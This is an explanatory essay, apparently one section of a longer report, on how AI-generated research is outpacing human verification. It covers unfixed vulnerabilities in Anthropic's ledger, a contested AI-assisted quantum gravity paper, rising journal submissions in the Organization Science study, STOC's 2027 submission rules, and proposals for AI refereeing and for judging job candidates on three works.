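There is no running count of predicted crystals waiting for a chemist, but there is a measure of a comparable backlog in software. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI has found in other people's programs. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the programs' maintainers. About 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

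Little of this delay comes from testing, because computers can run most of the necessary tests in minutes or hours. A maintainer first has to confirm that the flaw is real and can do harm. Then someone has to change the code without breaking anything that relies on it, which requires knowing why the code is written as it is. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs. AI can also write fixes, but a careful maintainer will want to read those too.

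The 4% figure probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws that the ledger still listed as unrepaired. Some flaws are also less dangerous than others. Still, attackers can use a flaw until it is repaired, whereas an unread theorem or an unmade crystal rarely hurts anybody.

### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

Physicists sometimes have neither a quick test nor a laboratory experiment to check a result. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), which appeared on 25 November 2026, proposes a quantum theory of gravity, something physicists have sought for about a century. Chandrasekaran developed several of the paper's calculations and proofs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).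 Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, notes that Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist, also works at OpenAI and that physicists were divided over the paper within three days.

Einstein's theory describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime. Chandrasekaran starts from a region called a causal diamond. Light spreading out from one event and light converging on a later event form two cones, which enclose the diamond and meet in a surface called the corner. He first solves Einstein's equations on the cones, then applies quantum theory to the quantities still free to vary.

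He also defines a "clock" by how far light travels from near the diamond's first tip to the corner. Gravitational waves crossing the light's path increase the reading. Setting a maximum reading therefore limits both the size of the corner and the amount of gravitational radiation. Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond with such a limit has only finitely many independent quantum states. This would fit the physics of black holes, whose entropy is

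S = A / (4Għ),

where A is the black hole's surface area, G measures the strength of gravity and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, in units where the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant are 1. An entropy of S corresponds to roughly e^S states, which is a finite number. The paper also reproduces a known correction to this formula.

Four days after the paper appeared, Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that the paper had not established that the number of states is finite. The objection comes from the uncertainty principle, under which certain pairs of quantities can't both have small fluctuations. When two suitable patterns of gravitational wave are squeezed into a stretch of width h along one ray of light, their combined fluctuations have a minimum that grows like 1/h as the stretch gets shorter. These fluctuations add to the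 clock reading. As the theory includes finer detail, the lowest possible reading therefore exceeds any fixed limit, and the diamond has no allowed states.

The obvious fix is to subtract the fluctuations present even in empty space. Mogni shows that a simplified clock of this kind, under certain technical assumptions, would allow infinitely many states. The first argument also concerns a simplified version, in which the waves are weak, and Mogni accepts that it might not hold in the full theory. As a test, he conjectures that no state in the full theory has a finite amount of this effect, which a single counterexample would refute. Chandrasekaran had acknowledged that a related step, about which states have a finite clock reading, still needed a rigorous proof.

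Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, was more dismissive, one day after the paper appeared. Oppenheim, a physicist who works on a rival theory, suggests three quick tests for any proposal:

1. It should give the right black hole entropy by counting states.
2. It should not depend on the coordinates used to describe spacetime.
3. It should reduce to Einstein's theory where quantum effects are negligible.

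He thinks the paper passes none of them. In his view, it obtains the entropy by a different route, assumes the second property instead of proving it, and derives the third from an operator it never constructs.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against them. They listed 21, and judged that the paper solves one, sidesteps seven, avoids six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. He had not checked every detail of their work. The list still gives a physicist who knows the subject specific things to check, but it can't replace an expert's judgement about whether the paper fails on each point.

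Oppenheim says physics has nothing like Lean. This is true for checking whether a theory describes nature, but some claims in physics papers are mathematical. Whether the diamond has finitely many states, for example, is a mathematical question, and Lean could check a proof once somebody had written exact definitions. Chandrasekaran's paper is in ordinary physicists' language, so formalising it would probably mean settling many of the points its critics dispute.

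An experimental test is even further off. The energy at which quantum gravity should become obvious is about 10¹⁵ times what the largest particle collider reaches, and nobody has detected a graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Chandrasekaran describes a calculation of how two gravitons scatter off each other as an important test and leaves it to future work. Physicists could compare the result with what they already expect at low energies, but not with a measurement. For now, the delay is entirely in understanding the theory. Theorists might rule it out by finding a contradiction, but showing that it is consistent would not tell them whether it is true.

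People outside the field may find it hard to tell such a result from a verified one. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), published after both critiques, includes the theory among 13 famous problems that people claimed to have solved with AI in 2026. Pagel, a mathematician, calls it a "candidate" theory, but the same list includes the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof several independent kernels had checked. Readers who look only at the total could easily give both the same weight.

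### Predictions that nobody can explain

A theory that made correct predictions would be valuable even if people couldn't understand it, just as patients benefit from drugs that nobody can fully explain. Lotz and Wenzel describe how laboratories already establish trust in blood analysers and similar machines. Technicians test a machine on samples with known values, then rely on its readings without checking each one. This works if the task stays the same and later samples resemble the test samples. AlphaFold meets these conditions for many ordinary proteins, but an AI agent that gets a new research question every day does not.

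Scientists may not notice when the conditions no longer hold. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, which predict where a small molecule will attach to a protein. They altered the protein to remove the amino acids that normally hold the molecule. The programs often still placed the molecule in the same spot, probably because their training data contained so many examples of it there. A chemist who knew what had held the molecule in place would have expected it to come loose. Scientists could not have predicted this error from the programs' good record on natural proteins.

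Jeannot says that scientists who could use AI-made theories but not understand them would also find it harder to form new hypotheses by analogy, connect findings in different fields and explain results to the public. The loss depends on what is opaque. Nobody can fully explain how AlphaFold arrives at a structure, but a biologist can look at the structure, see which parts touch and guess what would happen if one of them changed. Jeannot is more worried about theories whose concepts people cannot understand, which would give scientists nothing comparable to look at.

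AI can sometimes also help explain why a discovery works. In 2025 Denise Catacutan, Jon Stokes and colleagues reported a new antibiotic, enterololin, that kills certain gut bacteria and spares most others. An AI program predicted in under two minutes which group of proteins the drug attacks. The researchers then bred resistant bacteria and found mutations in the genes for those proteins. These mutations and further tests supported the prediction. The work took about six months, compared with up to two years for a typical study of how an antibiotic works.

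## What journals and conferences record

The journal with the most detailed records was still keeping up with refereeing in early 2026, largely because it had recruited many more volunteer editors. By November, a leading conference in theoretical computer science had received about twice as many papers as the year before. Its organisers now ask authors to show that they understand their own work.

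### How long refereeing normally takes

Refereeing was slow long before AI could write papers. The American Mathematical Society (2005) tells editors of its journals to write to any author who has waited 12 months for a decision, explain the delay and offer to let them withdraw the paper. The society also surveys mathematics journals every year, and in 2013 the median time from submission to acceptance ranged from a few months at some to nearly a year and a half at others, according to a summary in *average time alloted for manuscript* (2019).

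The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* (2025) gives more recent figures. At the society's *Journal*, the median time to a first decision fell from 51 days in 2023 to 38 in 2025, and the time from submission to acceptance fell from 321 days to 265. Smaller journals can be faster. Communications in Mathematics' *Statistics* gives a median of 102 days to acceptance in 2025. That year the journal's editors requested 334 reviews and accepted 23 papers, or about 15 requests per acceptance.

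At the most selective journals, papers take much longer to appear. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) measured the time between when articles were posted on arXiv and when they were published in the *Annals of Mathematics* from 1996 to 2012. Even in the fastest year the median was 526 days, though this includes time some authors spent waiting for comments before they submitted.

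Referees spend little of this time reading. First Proof's referees needed about a day and a half for each short answer, and even three full weeks of work on a long paper would take up only a small part of 265 days. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) attributes much of the delay to editors searching for referees, referees putting off the work, repeated rounds of revision and a queue for production. A journal can therefore speed up without anyone reading faster. The London Mathematical Society did so mainly by reorganising its editors.

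### The Organization Science study

Four editors of the management journal *Organization Science* have published the fullest account of how AI has affected a journal's workload. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines 6,957 submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. It reports that submissions have risen by 42% since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Covid-19 pandemic raised submissions by about 20%.

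The 42% comes from comparing the period from January 2022 through November 2023 with the same months two years later. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so it is not strictly a pre-ChatGPT baseline.

To detect AI writing, the editors ran each abstract through a program called Pangram, which gives a score from 0% (written by a person) to 100% (written by AI). In an independent test, Pangram flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. Nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT scored as human. The editors also checked 230 full manuscripts and found that a high score for the abstract usually meant a high score for the rest, though individual papers varied a lot. Pangram scores only the writing, so a paper that an AI researched and a person wrote up would score as human.

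The table covers papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. "Invited to revise" means the editors asked for a new version instead of rejecting the paper.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without refereeing | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

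Papers with a little AI writing did at least as well as those with almost none, but papers with a lot of it did much worse. Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors rejected papers because they recognised the AI writing. AI may not have made the papers worse, either; authors with weak papers may rely on it more. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the amount of AI writing no longer made a significant difference to the decision.

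Abstracts also became harder to read. Their average score on a standard readability formula, which uses the length of words and sentences, fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Abstracts with more AI writing had longer words and more jargon, but also less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. The formula does not measure whether a long word was the right one. Readability explains only a small part of the rejections. An abstract one standard deviation easier to read was two or three percentage points less likely to be rejected without refereeing. An abstract scored as 100% AI writing was about 19 points more likely to be rejected this way than one scored as 0%, after allowing for readability and for whether the authors worked in English-speaking countries.

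The weakest papers still took up referees' time. Of the 473 papers with scores above 70%, editors sent 144 to referees and invited revisions of 15, about one in ten of those refereed. Among papers with scores below 15%, editors invited revisions of more than one in five of those refereed.

The journal coped by increasing its deputy editors, who make the first decision on each paper, from six to eleven, and its senior editors from about 30 to about 60. This kept the number of papers per referee roughly steady, but some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. All of them are volunteers, and the report says that "the humans are getting tired".

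### How much of the growth is due to AI

Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all the growth at *Organization Science* to AI, because the number of papers with little or no AI writing fell after ChatGPT's release while every group with more AI writing grew. This fairly describes the papers, but it probably overstates how many would not exist without AI.

Suppose a journal used to get 100 papers, all written by people, and now gets 142, of which 62 contain AI writing and 80 do not. About 20 of the 62 have presumably replaced papers that people would once have written unaided. The other 42 account for the whole increase, but some of them might have arrived even without AI, since submissions were already rising before ChatGPT.

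A comparison between business schools gives better evidence that AI caused some of the growth. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in certain journals, including *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues identified 48 schools that sharply increased their output in those journals after the ranking appeared, and matched them with 48 that had published equally often before the ranking but responded less to it. After ChatGPT's release, each school in the first group submitted about 1.2 more papers a year than would be expected from its match's submissions, and almost all the extra papers contained AI writing. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference was about 0.8 papers a year and less certain. AI seems to have had the largest effect where people already had strong reasons to publish more.

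Many journals handle submissions through a system called ScholarOne. Dahl, who runs it, reports that these journals received 33% more papers in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after a 17% increase the year before. Submissions rose by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 in the first quarter of 2025, and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500.

People who rush out papers with AI may be targeting small journals, which have the least staff to screen them. But part of the contrast could come from grouping journals by how many papers they received in early 2025. A journal that normally gets 20 papers a quarter but happened to get 12 then would count as small, and would seem to grow by two-thirds when it returned to normal. The percentages also don't measure workload, since an 81% increase means about eight extra papers for a journal that had ten, while a 20%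 increase means 400 for one that had 2,000.

ScholarOne does not measure AI writing, and Dahl says that its data cannot show how much of the growth is legitimate. From 2022 to 2025, decisions rose by 43% and rejections without peer review by 72%. The number of these rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances rose by only about 17%. These figures show that editors have become stricter or papers weaker. A journal that publishes a fixed number of articles would have to become stricter even if all the new papers were good.

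Some journals have temporarily stopped taking submissions. Notes on Number Theory and Discrete Mathematics' *NNTDM suspends new submissions from 1 December 2025 to 1 February 2026* (2025) reports that submissions had outgrown what its volunteer editors and referees could handle, but does not attribute the increase to AI. Cyberpsychology's *Decisions and Reviews Statistics for 2025* (2026) reports that the journal received more papers but no more good ones, took longer to make first decisions and introduced a summer break.

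### Weak papers and correct papers

Journals spend far less on weak papers than on good ones. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Tim Vines, whose company makes software for checking manuscripts, roughly estimates the costs. He assumes that journals receive 15 million submissions a year. Editors reject half at once, at a cost of $20 each, and another fifth after refereeing, at $100 each. They accept the remaining 30%, at $250 each. The total is nearly $1.6 billion a year, not counting the referees' unpaid time.

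Five million more papers would increase submissions by a third. If they were weak and editors rejected them immediately, they would add $100 million to costs, or about 6%. If they were correct and worth publishing, they would add $1.25 billion, or about 79%. Referees, who are harder to find than money, would also do most of the unpaid work. According to a comment on Dahl's post, ScholarOne's previous annual report shows that researchers' availability to review fell by almost a third between 2018 and 2024.

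*Organization Science* has mostly had to deal with weak papers. By contrast, many of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean certificates and concerned problems that experts cared about. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to find. In a message that Aaronson quotes, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used a strange new code where Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural one might work.

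No filter for false or trivial results would stop such a paper. An editor could reject it for bad writing, but that would turn away one of the most important results in the field. An editor who accepted it would have to find referees willing to work out what it means. If journals received more correct papers than they could publish, they would have to choose the most interesting ones, and Lean cannot check how interesting a result is. The commenter who pointed out that researchers are less available to review also suggests giving every paper a light check and keeping full refereeing for those where it matters most. A Lean proof already does much of the light check for a theorem, so referees could spend their time on whether the result is interesting and well explained.

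### STOC's experiment

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has gone furthest in changing its rules. It and the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS) are the two most prestigious conferences in theoretical computer science, and a paper there can help a young researcher get a job. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the area or why anyone cares about it. The organisers worry about too many papers to discuss, more mediocre papers, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

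For the 2027 conference, they therefore adopted several rules as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must be human, give their names and post the paper publicly before the deadline. In previous years referees did not see who had written a paper.
- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the result, its context and the ideas behind the proof.
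- Authors and referees may use AI, but they have to disclose it, and referees need the authors' consent.

Despite these rules, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, against about 800 in each of the two previous years. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. The limit restricts only people who would otherwise have submitted six or more papers, and it does not cap the number of newcomers. October's famous results may also have prompted some of the papers, since the deadline was 2 November, a week after OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

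The programme committee has 99 members and plans to send its decisions by 1 February, 13 weeks after the deadline. If three members read each paper, every member would have about 50 papers. STOC requires authors to present their main ideas in the first twelve pages and lets the committee decide how much of the rest to read. Reading only those pages at an hour a page, roughly the pace of First Proof's referees, would take each member 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. With 800 papers, it would have taken about seven weeks. Outside referees will do much of the reading, but the committee can't check every proof that carefully.

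The videos are a quicker test. Watching all 1,665 once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and give the talk in person, although AI may help with the slides. Referees don't have to watch a video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

This is close to Tao's proposal that researchers publish only what they can explain in a clear, expert-level talk. A recording is a weaker test than a live talk, because nobody can interrupt with a question and an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote. The author would still need some effort to learn half an hour of material well enough to present it, and would probably understand the paper better afterward. A correct proof can also fail this test if nobody can explain it. If that were true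 of the Unique Games proof, a conference would gain little from having someone present it, and the proof is public anyway.

### Limits at other venues

Submissions to other theory conferences have risen too, by 50% at the latest SODA and 66% at the latest ITCS, according to STOC's organisers. The organisers of FOCS are also considering changes. In early December, Aaronson used his introduction to Braverman's essay to invite theorists to fill in a survey on how FOCS should adapt.

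ICLR, a large machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. STOC's organisers report that ICLR still received 60,000 submissions for 2027, compared with 20,000 the year before. The rule for newcomers may well keep out hasty work by people who don't know the field's standards, but it lets established researchers submit twenty times as many papers, though they can generate them with AI as easily as anyone. Unlike STOC, ICLR hides authors' names from referees, so a referee cannot consider an author's reputation.

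arXiv, where people post papers without refereeing, has also tightened its rules. In October 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already refereed and accepted them. This saves its volunteer moderators work but passes some of it on to journals and conferences. STOC's requirement that authors post their papers publicly sends work the other way.

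Gartenberg and colleagues suggest a fee that increases with the number of papers an author has under review at once. They admit that it might hurt people with little money, as well as the few who write many good papers. Vines would rather make authors share their data and code before submitting, because people with fabricated or messy data would go elsewhere. An editor of an environmental science journal replied that the journal had required this for about ten years, and that when authors say their data are available, something is usually missing, so somebody has to check the data too.

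### What AI referees catch and miss

Referees also use AI. Gartenberg and colleagues found signs of AI use in more than 30% of recent reviews at *Organization Science*. They compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits. When reviewers used AI, they commented more on theory and less on data, and their reviews were much harder to read. Papers with such reviews were no more likely to be rejected, probably because editors ignored those reviews or relied on the other ones.

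Human referees are not a very high standard to compare AI with. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (Dougherty and Kiesler, 2026) describes an experiment at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in which two committees independently judged the same 166 papers. They disagreed on 43. Since both committees rejected most of the papers, only about half of those accepted by one were also accepted by the other.

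AI comments on papers can match referees' comments about as often as referees' comments match each other. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review thousands of papers that people had already refereed. For papers in *Nature* journals, about 31% of GPT-4's points also appeared in a given referee's report, compared with 29% for two human referees. But its comments tended to be generic, such as a request for more experiments, and it often struggled to criticise a study's design in depth. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results probably underestimate what AI can do. They also measure agreement with referees, so an AI would get no credit for finding an error the referees missed.

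AI is better suited to narrow checks with a definite answer. Dougherty and Kiesler cite an analysis of 2.5 million papers that found about 147,000 references in 2025 alone to works that don't exist. Software can look up every reference in a paper within minutes, a job that referees find tedious and often skip. It is harder to check whether a real reference supports the claim, and a referee might skip reading the source because a program wrongly marked the claim as supported.

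Proofs are another promising case for AI review, because people can often confirm a mistake once it has been pointed out. For its 2026 conference, STOC let authors have an AI system review their papers before submission, and promised not to store the papers or use them for training. Authors could fix real errors and ignore false alarms, and acceptance did not depend on the AI's review.

A trial like this can show which errors an AI catches but not how many it misses, because nobody knows how many the papers contain. A reader commenting on Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* asked whether anyone had tried the system on the bogus P versus NP solutions that arrive in Aaronson's inbox. This is a sensible test, since experts are confident that those manuscripts are wrong. A harder test would be to plant subtle errors in correct proofs and count how many the system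 finds.

Even a good AI referee could become less useful once authors learn what it checks for. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) points to earlier efforts to make psychology and other fields more reliable, which encouraged practices such as announcing a study's plan in advance. When journals require such signs of quality, authors concentrate on displaying them and neglect work that earns no credit, such as better theory. An AI referee would make this easier, because authors could run the same model on their own drafts and revise until it found no more problems. These revisions might fix real errors in a proof but only hide them in an empirical paper.

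### Judging candidates on three works

Limits and filters don't change authors' reasons for submitting papers. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, repeats the saying that "Deans can't read but they can count", and admits that computer scientists on hiring committees often count papers too. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals* (2026) quotes Lamar Pierce, editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, who wants to redesign research evaluation from scratch instead of adjusting peer review.

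A group of theoretical computer scientists has made a more modest proposal, which Fortnow recommends. Hiring committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly than before, for example through a blackboard talk.

Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the German and Dutch research funders already judge applicants on a few selected publications, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has sat on asked for three papers. Only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did the same. Where committees ask for three papers, a fourth does almost nothing for the applicant. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, an appeal from September, the doctoral student Harlev (2026) urges committees to announce what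 they will reward in the current hiring season, because people choose their projects long before they apply.

Under the limit, a candidate could still generate fifty papers and submit the best three, so the test of understanding matters more. Other evidence of who did the work is getting less reliable. Fortnow expects candidates to word their statements about AI use carefully once committees start using the statements to judge them, and he notes that many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. A blackboard talk with questions is much harder to fake. But a committee can give an hour to each of five finalists, not to several hundred applicants, so it would need another way to choose the finalists. Fortnow suggests that AI could make the first selection and even conduct interviews, though he suspects that departments would feel queasy about it.
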